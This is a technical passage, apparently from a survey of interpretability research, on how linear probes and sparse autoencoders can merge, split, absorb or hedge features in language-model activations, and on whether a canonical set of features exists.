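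Coarse maps of images have a similar problem. An *attribution map* highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that compute a map 7 pixels wide and enlarge it to the image's width of 224. Each of the map's 49 original values then covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging the map only smooths the boundaries between blocks. In one example, the enlarged maps for images of a square, a triangle and a circle were nearly identical, even though they should have highlighted different pixels. A user who saw only the maps might conclude that the classifier had used the same evidence each time.

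### What a high score shows

A probe might succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can do well only by memorizing the labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer could be about as accurate as linear ones at identifying parts of speech but much less selective.

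High selectivity still doesn't show that a probe has found a single feature. The abuse probe could be very selective while merging insults and threats, since both have directions in the layer and random labels don't. Shi and colleagues add that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, so a successful probe doesn't show that the trained network uses the property.

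*How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best possible score from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from all of it. In one test, a small network had to combine the results of several studies, and a probe for a quantity required for this had an R² of 0.64. The R² fell to 0.40 on a different kind of data, but this doesn't necessarily mean the representation had become worse, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe had covered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 78% of the available range before the change and 82% after it.

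Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies, which argued that language models represent geography, positions in the board game Othello, the truth of statements, and users' demographic traits. Some of the claims held up when compared with a floor based on the text alone, while the text largely explained others. This comparison is useful for checking whether the model has added anything to its input. But the probe for insults and threats could also score well above its floor, so the comparison would not reveal that its label mixes two concepts.

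The test data can also hide a merge. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. In ordinary text, however, paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. The F1 score was still high because few of the randomly chosen negative examples were section titles. Paper titles are also rare in real text, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false alarm rate is low, as in the earlier example with a million features.

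Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many false alarms from a probe may indicate a concept broader than the label, or a neuron with several meanings, while many misses may indicate a narrower concept. For example, a neuron they found with a probe for passive verbs also responded to neighbouring prepositions.

### Sparse autoencoder latents as inputs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might expose a mixed label if it had one latent for insults and another for threats, because a probe that used only a few latents would show which ones it had combined. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents make better inputs for probes, using 113 datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding latent-based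 probes to the ordinary methods available to choose from gave no consistent improvement. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also saw no benefit from SAE codes in their classifiers.

These comparisons measure how well a probe predicts the labels, not whether it reveals that a label covers two concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at uses closer to that problem, and found that latents helped to find misleading correlations and bad labels in datasets and seemed promising for probes that combine several tokens. In each case, though, they could get similar results with simpler methods.

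### When a coarse probe is enough

If a moderator would remove insults and threats alike, a probe that can't distinguish them is good enough. The combined sycophancy probe for Llama was at least as good on each kind of sycophancy as a probe trained on that kind alone. Coarse directions can also work for *steering*, changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each, yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones. Earlier researchers could steer sycophancy without dividing it into kinds. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain this with a result by Nora Belrose, that a difference of means taken from mixed labels still overlaps with the directions of the concepts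 in the mixture.

Even a coarse probe needs testing on each kind separately, because the mix of kinds can change. The difference-of-means probe for abuse, with its threshold at 0.46, catches about 80% of abusive comments when 30% of them are threats. If threats rise to 90%, the same probe at the same layer catches about 43%.

The distinction also matters when the kinds need different treatment. A direction for agreement in general works poorly against sycophancy because suppressing it would also suppress agreement with users who are right. Baez and colleagues steered Llama with a combined direction or with separate directions for factual and opinion sycophancy, each with its own strength. They excluded settings that produced too many answers fitting neither label. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy was 14% with the combined direction and 7% with separate ones. For factual sycophancy, the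 lowest rates were 11% and 9%.

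## How sparse autoencoders merge and split features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary by minimizing a loss that is low when the SAE reconstructs activation vectors accurately with few active latents. The loss does not measure whether the latents match the network's features, so a dictionary that merges or splits features can have a lower loss than the correct one.

### The algorithm

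The encoder converts an activation vector h into the values z₁ to z_D of the latents:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e).

Each row of the matrix E holds the weights that one latent applies to the activations, e adds a constant to each result, and c is a fixed offset. The decoder adds the offset back and rebuilds the activation vector from the dictionary directions d₁ to d_D:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_D d_D.

Training adjusts E, e, c and the directions to reduce the average of

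|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_D).

ISTA minimizes almost the same expression for a given dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and it computes the latent values in one pass. The second term, called the L1 penalty, increases with the value of each active latent. Training could lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling a direction's length and halving its latent's value. To prevent this, training methods usually hold the directions at length 1 or include their lengths in the penalty.

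The L1 penalty also makes latents activate too weakly. For a feature with value 1 and a latent with the correct direction, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value and λ is the penalty weight. This loss is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage on a toy model by keeping the same latents active and refitting their values, which rose by 22.5%.

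A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and the same refitting changed its values by only 0.05%. Its encoder keeps the K largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. In the BatchTopK variant, K is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Anyone training an SAE has to choose the dictionary size D and the average number of latents active on one input (L0). TopK sets L0 directly, while the L1 version controls it through λ. D limits how many directions the SAE can learn, and L0 limits how many of them can be used to reconstruct one activation vector. Nobody knows the correct values of D and L0 for a language model.

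### Splitting

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues described *feature splitting*, in which a small dictionary has one latent for a general concept and a larger dictionary has several latents for parts of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that may split into "algebra" and "geometry".

Suppose every token starting with the letter L adds a direction g to the activation vector, plus u if the letter is a capital or v if it is lowercase. The three directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the two cases are equally common. With only one latent for these tokens, the best direction is the average of the two cases, and the squared error is 0.5 on every token. With two latents, along g + u and g + v, the error is zero and each token still needs only one active latent.

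Separate latents for g, u and v would also give zero error, but each token would activate two of them. With directions of length 1, the L1 penalty would be 2λ per token instead of 1.41λ. A dictionary with no latent for the letter itself therefore has the lowest loss.

Chanin and colleagues found this split in a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE is from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind published. One latent was active on tokens starting with "l" and another on tokens starting with "L". A classifier for the letter improved by about 0.08 in F1 with two latents instead of one, while each further latent added less than 0.01. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splitting was more common at low L0.

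A split like this does little harm, because both latents are easy to find and a user can combine them. Latents for arbitrary combinations are more misleading. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions an SAE that has latents for "red" and "triangle" and learns another for "red triangle". A red triangle then activates one latent instead of two, but the extra latent suggests a third feature that the network may not have.

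### Absorption

Splitting is harder to notice when the general latent remains but fails to fire on a few of the inputs it should cover. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a feature for "short" is active, a feature for "starts with S" is active too. Let these features have perpendicular unit directions, a for "starts with S" and b for "short", and let each feature have the value 1 when active. Suppose "short" makes up 5% of inputs and other words starting with S make up 20%.

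A correct SAE has one latent along a and one along b. In an alternative solution, the "short" latent has the direction a + b, and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent subtracts the reading for "short", so that it computes ReLU(a · h − b · h). The latents then have these values:

| Input | Share of inputs | Correct SAE: "starts with S", "short" | Alternative: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
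| Other words starting with S | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Everything else | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both SAEs rebuild every activation vector exactly, so their training losses differ only in the penalty. For "short", the correct SAE adds a and b, while the alternative uses the single direction a + b. The latent values add up to an average of 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 in the correct SAE and 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 in the alternative. Training therefore favours the alternative, whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

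They also prove that the penalty falls steadily between the two solutions. If the "short" latent has the direction b + δa, and the other latent's encoder subtracts δ times the reading for "short", the average is

0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ),

which decreases all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1. The proof allows the direction a + b to have length 1.41, which makes the penalty look lower than it would be under a length restriction. With all directions held at length 1, the "short" latent needs a value of 1.41 and the average is 0.27. That is still below 0.30, and the penalty still falls steadily along the way.

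TopK SAEs have the same problem even though they have no L1 penalty. If only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary can represent only one of the two features on "short", which gives an average squared error of 0.05, while the alternative dictionary has no error.

In simulations with four features and four latents, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered independent features perfectly but learned the absorbing solution when one feature implied another. Absorption was only partial when the specific feature could also occur without the general one. In one test where this happened 5% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the specific feature was present, instead of falling to zero.

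The "short" example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE. One latent in an early layer detected tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A second latent, for variants of that word, was active instead. Its direction had an overlap of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's overlap. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the first latent was on the tokens it detected, so it contributed a similar amount of the probe's direction.

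Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the word's first letter and set the "short" latent to zero, which greatly weakened the model's preference for "S". When they removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero, there was no longer a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model used spelling information carried by the "short" latent.

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers looked at tokens that the probe classified correctly even though all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent overlapped with the probe and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones. The count is probably too low because it misses general latents that are weakened but still active, and cases where several latents share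 the absorbed direction.

The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a different token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, avoids this by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This measure works in any layer but gives no direct evidence that the model uses the contribution.

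### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the SAE has only one latent for both, it can lower the loss by mixing them into a single direction. With the same frequencies as before, a latent along a misses the "short" feature on 5% of inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Ignoring the penalty and the constants, the best single direction is a + 0.24b, which reduces the error to 0.038. The latent then responds to every word starting with S, but 24% more strongly to "short".

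Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this *feature hedging*. When they trained a one-latent SAE with these frequencies, its latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, which matches the calculation. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, which is squared, so one large error counts more than two small ones. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help here because "short" never appears without "starts with S", so mixing it in doesn't activate the latent on any more inputs.

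Hedging can also occur when features are correlated but neither implies the other. In the same kind of toy model, a latent for one feature also picked up part of a positively correlated one, though a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the other feature, and the penalty made no difference. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned the features correctly in both cases.

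To look for hedging in language-model SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked whether the old dictionary directions had changed along the new ones. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should disappear from the old one. As a control, they continued training the original SAE on the same text and subtracted the change expected along random directions.

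In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. The small values at large widths are weaker evidence of hedging than the steep rise at small widths. Learned directions probably follow the main patterns in the activations more closely than random directions do, so ordinary changes during training could also produce a small positive hedging score.

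One example fits the explanation well. The researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to represent links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link style sheets.

### Too few or too many active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if L0 is wrong. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions a and b each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time (L0 = 1). If the latents have the correct directions, the SAE loses a feature whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.20. Changing the first latent's direction to a + 0.78b and keeping the second at b reduces the error to 0.044.

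Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove for two features that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. They observed this in a toy model with five features, an average of two active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly, but one with an L0 of 1.8 drifted away from the correct solution after starting there. One feature was correlated with the other four, and each of their latents picked up a component of its direction.

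When the correlations were negative, the latents contained negative amounts of that feature instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together. Their proof applies to any two features that ever occur together, even uncorrelated ones, but it leaves out the constants in the encoder and decoder. The trained toy models mixed only correlated features.

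Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which can lead them to reject a correct dictionary. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0.

If L0 is too high, the reconstruction error hardly constrains the directions. In a layer of m dimensions, any m linearly independent directions can rebuild every activation vector if their values can be positive or negative. Latent values can't be negative, but a large dictionary also contains many directions to choose from. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy layer with eight dimensions, which represented 22 features with about one active on a typical input. A feature counted as recovered if some dictionary direction, regardless of sign, had an overlap of at least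 0.90 with it:

| Active latents (K) | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The most accurate reconstruction came from the dictionary that recovered the fewest features.

To find a suitable L0 for a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average overlap between pairs of dictionary directions. Latents that contain parts of the same features overlap more, and in toy models the average overlap was lowest at the correct L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also performed best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too few active latents.

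The figure of 200 is uncertain. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range of higher values. *A is for Absorption* also reports an optimum lower than 200 for the same model. The best latents for first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. For rare letters such as Z, the lowest values worked best.

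These results may not conflict, because the right threshold can differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an SAE's L0 can be too high for some of its latents and too low for others. In their toy models, training that began with a high L0 and lowered it to the correct value found the right features, while training that began with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

### Rare features

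The reconstruction error is an average over inputs, so rare features have little effect on it. If a feature has the value 1 on a fraction p of inputs, leaving it out of the dictionary adds about p to the average squared error. The SAE also has fewer examples of rare features to learn from.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the effect with 3,200 synthetic features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and the most common appeared in 1 in 16 inputs, the rarest in 1 in 316,000. Leaving out the rarest feature therefore adds about 20,000 times less error than leaving out the most common one.

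The researchers gave each SAE the correct D of 3,200 and the correct L0 of 20. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a nested design) recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. An SAE can explain this much variance with so few features because, with this range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active.

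Rarity explains only part of the failure. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. The researchers attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on how many features can be active on each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But unequal frequencies did reduce TopK's recovery, from 99.9% to 43%.

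The test is also very demanding. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' threshold, even FISTA with the true dictionary would need about 200 dimensions here, twice as many as the layer has. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions themselves.

### When no latent matches a concept

When a latent is missing, a larger dictionary reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for splitting and absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) confirms that absorption, averaged over the 26 letters, increases as SAEs become wider and sparser. Chanin and colleagues saw a practical effect when they edited letter latents to try to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B reported. The edits worked better in SAEs with about 16,000 latents than in those with about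 65,000.

A larger dictionary also needs a higher L0. In the toy model with 50 features, an SAE with 50 latents did best at an L0 of 11, while one with 25 latents did best at about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. Enlarging the dictionary while keeping L0 fixed may therefore reduce one kind of mixing and increase another. Raising L0 along with dictionary size helps reduce absorption, until too many latents are active.

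More latents could also capture more of the rare features, but having enough for every feature doesn't guarantee this. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 of the 16,384 features in a synthetic test set. Results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this could be optimistic. Their SAEs had enough latents for every feature, yet most of the SAEs recovered fewer than a tenth of the features.

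The absence of a matching latent is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent a concept. A linear probe is a useful check, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. If the probe works, comparing its direction with the dictionary can suggest what went wrong:

| Possible cause | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Splitting | A few latents that together detect the concept much better than any one of them |
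| Absorption | A general latent that misses some examples, on which more specific latents supply the probe's direction |
| Hedging or a low L0 | Small positive or negative amounts of the probe's direction in many latents for related concepts |
| Rarity | No latent with much of the probe's direction, and few examples of the concept in the SAE's training data |

A general latent can score low without absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents for a letter were active on only 9–70% of its tokens. No other latent had absorbed the rest, so these SAEs had no latent for the letter.

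A dictionary direction that matches the probe can also be misleading, because the decoder holds the direction while the encoder determines when the latent is active. Bal found that for two of the 22 features a well-trained SAE appeared to recover, the matching latent was never active when the feature was present. One reason is that a network can store two features in opposite directions. A comparison that ignores sign matches both features to the same latent, but the ReLU lets that latent respond to only one of them.

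The examples that activate a latent most strongly don't show what it misses. If a latent seems to detect words starting with S, its top examples could all start with S even if it never activates on "short". Finding the gap requires a separate list of words starting with S, including the rare ones, and checking the latent on each word.

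## Whether there is one correct set of features

Researchers need a correct list of features to tell whether an SAE has merged two of them. In a synthetic test they write that list themselves, but a language model doesn't come with one. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE's features can differ from the researcher's list and still describe the network correctly, because the network itself may have merged the features.

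Defining a feature as a function from texts to numbers leaves open whether there is one correct set of features. "Mentions a dog", "mentions a small dog" and "mentions a dog or a bicycle" are all such functions, and a layer may make all three readable. The remaining question is whether the activations, or the network's use of them, single out one set.

### When data determine their own dictionary

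Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data in which every vector is a weighted sum of at most k out of n fixed directions. They prove that any other dictionary of n directions that rebuilds the same vectors, again using at most k directions for each, must consist of the original directions, reordered or rescaled. The proof requires that two different weightings of at most k of the original directions never produce the same vector, and that the data include enough examples of every combination of k directions.

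The proof is short when k = 1. Every vector is then a multiple of one feature's direction, and one example per feature is enough. Another dictionary that uses a single entry per example must have an entry along each feature's direction. Two features can't share an entry, because their directions would then be parallel and the features would not be distinct. Each of the n entries therefore matches exactly one feature.

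When k = 2, the examples that combine features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and another dictionary can reconstruct enough of them only if two of its entries span that plane. The same holds for features 1 and 3. These two planes meet in a single line, the direction of feature 1. The general proof extends this idea to larger combinations.

The theorem guarantees a unique answer given a great deal of data. If the examples are random, k + 1 of them for each combination of active features are enough, which comes to about 190 trillion examples with 100 features and ten active at a time. Fewer may also be enough.

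Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment with photographs that provides some evidence from real data. Small image patches were compressed to half their size with a random matrix, and a dictionary was learned from the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the striped, edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed photographs, so both versions of the data had led to the same code.

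Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite this theorem, along with work by Rémi Gribonval and others, for the general claim that a dictionary can be identified from data that are sparse and diverse enough. It is unknown whether a language model's activations meet that condition. Shi and colleagues note that the theorems apply only if their assumptions hold, or if somebody proves that small violations are harmless. They add that a latent with a recognizable meaning is not evidence of either.

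The theorem may not establish one correct set of features for activation vectors, because they are only approximately sums of a few directions. Some combinations of directions also never occur. For example, no text contains the word "short" without a word that starts with S. The absorbing dictionary and the correct one both reconstruct such data exactly with at most two active latents, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

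The theorem also compares only dictionaries of the same size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents has a lower SAE loss than the best dictionary of two latents. Finally, the theorem assumes that a sparse dictionary produced the data. It shows that at most one such dictionary of a given size exists, but not that a network has one.

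### SAEs of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from the larger SAE reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now represented it twice.

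Latents in the larger SAE tended to reduce the error if their directions overlapped by less than 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. In one SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 met this threshold when compared with an SAE half the size. One of the 657 represented the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 13% higher.

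There could be one correct set of features even if a small dictionary misses some of them, because a larger dictionary might contain them all. A harder test is whether the features are atomic, meaning that they can't be broken down into other features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. "Rugby" broke down into sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

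The parts were informative enough that a language model, given only their descriptions, picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that larger SAEs partly recombine what smaller ones represent separately. The sparsity penalty encourages this recombination, as in the earlier example of a latent for "red triangle".

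But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not break down into these parts. Related features can also share part of their directions, as "Christmas" and "December" do in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, so "Einstein" could overlap with "scientist" and still be a separate feature. Shi and colleagues add that the experiment broke down the SAE's weights but didn't test whether the network uses the parts.

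### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Even SAEs of the same size learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched latents between the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

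SAEs with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more of it in larger dictionaries and in TopK SAEs, and less after longer training or with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs with 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in one had a direction in the other with an overlap of at least 0.7. This criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder, but Paulo and Belrose found that the matching method made little difference to their own results. The size and type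 of SAE probably explain more of the gap between the two studies than the looser criterion does.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Their results show that no single SAE can be trusted to provide that list. The list could still exist, because training can produce different SAEs even when one set of features is correct. Agreement between seeds would not prove that the list exists, since every SAE could absorb the same feature in the same way.

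In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than made up for the unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. After a little further training, a new SAE built from directions shared by many runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

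Together, the unstable latents of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs learned different directions within the same region. This can happen if the activations in a plane spread out evenly in a round cloud. Any two perpendicular directions then describe the cloud equally well, and the starting weights determine which pair the SAE learns.

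The same thing happened in a synthetic test where the true directions were known. The SAEs recovered the right region but not the individual features, so SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features even when there is a correct set. In GPT-2, though, the shared region was large, about 60% of the layer's width by one measure of dimension, so agreement on the region still leaves many possible sets of features.

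### Features that need more than one dimension

The dispute so far assumes that each feature has one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues that some features need several. It calls a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting its coordinates can divide it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. Anything that can't be divided in either way counts as one feature with several dimensions.

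Days of the week seem to be such a feature. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days form a circle in calendar order. A day's horizontal position on the circle restricts its vertical position, so the two coordinates are not independent. A straight line passes through at most two of the seven points, so no choice of axes puts most days at zero on either axis. Real activations are less tidy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to dividing in either way.

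This definition doesn't always produce a unique set of features. A perfectly round, bell-shaped cloud counts as reducible because its coordinates are independent. But they are independent for every pair of perpendicular axes, so the definition doesn't determine which two features the cloud divides into.

An SAE could represent the circle with a few directions that span its plane, but most days would then need two active latents, so the sparsity penalty favours separate latents for different stretches of the circle. Engels and colleagues used this to find circles by grouping dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and plotting what each group reconstructs. The directions for seven evenly spaced days would each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, enough to link all seven in a chain even though Monday and Thursday point almost opposite ways.

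Whether a latent merges two features depends on what counts as a feature. If each day of the week is a feature, a latent that activates on both Saturday and Sunday merges two. If the whole week is one circular feature, the same latent covers part of it, and seven separate latents, one for each day, would split it.

Researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B which day or month comes a given time after another. Transferring only the circular part of a layer's activations from one question to another had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers took this to show that the circle can be enough for the task, not that the models compute with it. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the shape alone can't show whether there is one feature or twelve.

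*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the number of features is even less clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue a text whose lines all have a maximum width, which requires it to track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of their variation. A linear probe also reads the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own might suggest that the network stores it along a single direction.

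A dictionary with ten million entries covered this curve with ten latents. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the relative strength of neighbouring latents showed where on the curve the count lay. One could therefore say that the layer has 150 features, ten, or one. The figure of 150 is the least plausible, because probes trained to identify the exact count were typically off by about five characters. The layer doesn't reliably separate 42 from 43, so an SAE that merges them loses little information.

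Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. The latents helped them find the mechanism without knowing what to look for, but describing it with latents takes many small pieces and interactions, which they call a complexity tax. The curve is simpler, but they could draw it only because they already knew that the variable was a character count.

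### Choosing a scale

If the same layer supports several descriptions, the right one may depend on what a researcher wants to know. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) seek a more principled way to choose, using *renormalisation*, the framework physicists use to describe one system at different scales.

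A simple model of a magnet is a grid of atoms that each point up or down. Physicists group the atoms into blocks, replace each block with a single average value, and adjust the forces between blocks so that the coarser model still predicts large-scale measurements correctly. As they repeat this, some parameters matter more at each step and others become negligible. Merging distinct atoms is not an error here, because the details the coarse model drops have almost no effect on what it predicts.

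Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two limits on detail in a neural network. One comes from the network itself, which learns to represent only some of the structure in its training data. The other comes from the interpretability tool and depends on settings such as dictionary size and sparsity. A tool finer than the network would draw distinctions that the network never learned. A coarser tool is acceptable if the details it omits barely affect the behaviour in question. The researchers hope to develop guarantees that this condition holds, or at least warning signs for when it doesn't.

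The choice of scale depends on the question, but a coarse description can still be wrong. A latent that represents scientists in general may be fine for predicting whether a text is about physics but useless for predicting which name comes next.

This research agenda doesn't yet include a method for finding the right scale. Physicists can order details by distance or energy, but several quantities could serve this purpose in a network, such as the length of text that a feature depends on. Greenspan and colleagues do not expect one canonical scheme, and they doubt that a single setting such as dictionary size can serve as a proxy for scale.

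Usha Bhalla and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarize, give a reason to share that doubt. Most of the SAEs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B had some latents for decades and others for the last digit of a year. A decade latent groups 1987 with 1983, while a last-digit latent groups it with 1977. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other, so the two don't fit on a single scale from coarse to fine.

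### What the rest of the network distinguishes

A defender of a correct set can reply that the network itself fixes which distinctions matter, through what its later layers do with them. Suppose a layer holds h = f₁a + f₂b, and a tool reports only the total f₁ + f₂, dividing it equally between the directions a and b. Its reconstruction is then off by

(f₁ − f₂)(a − b)/2.

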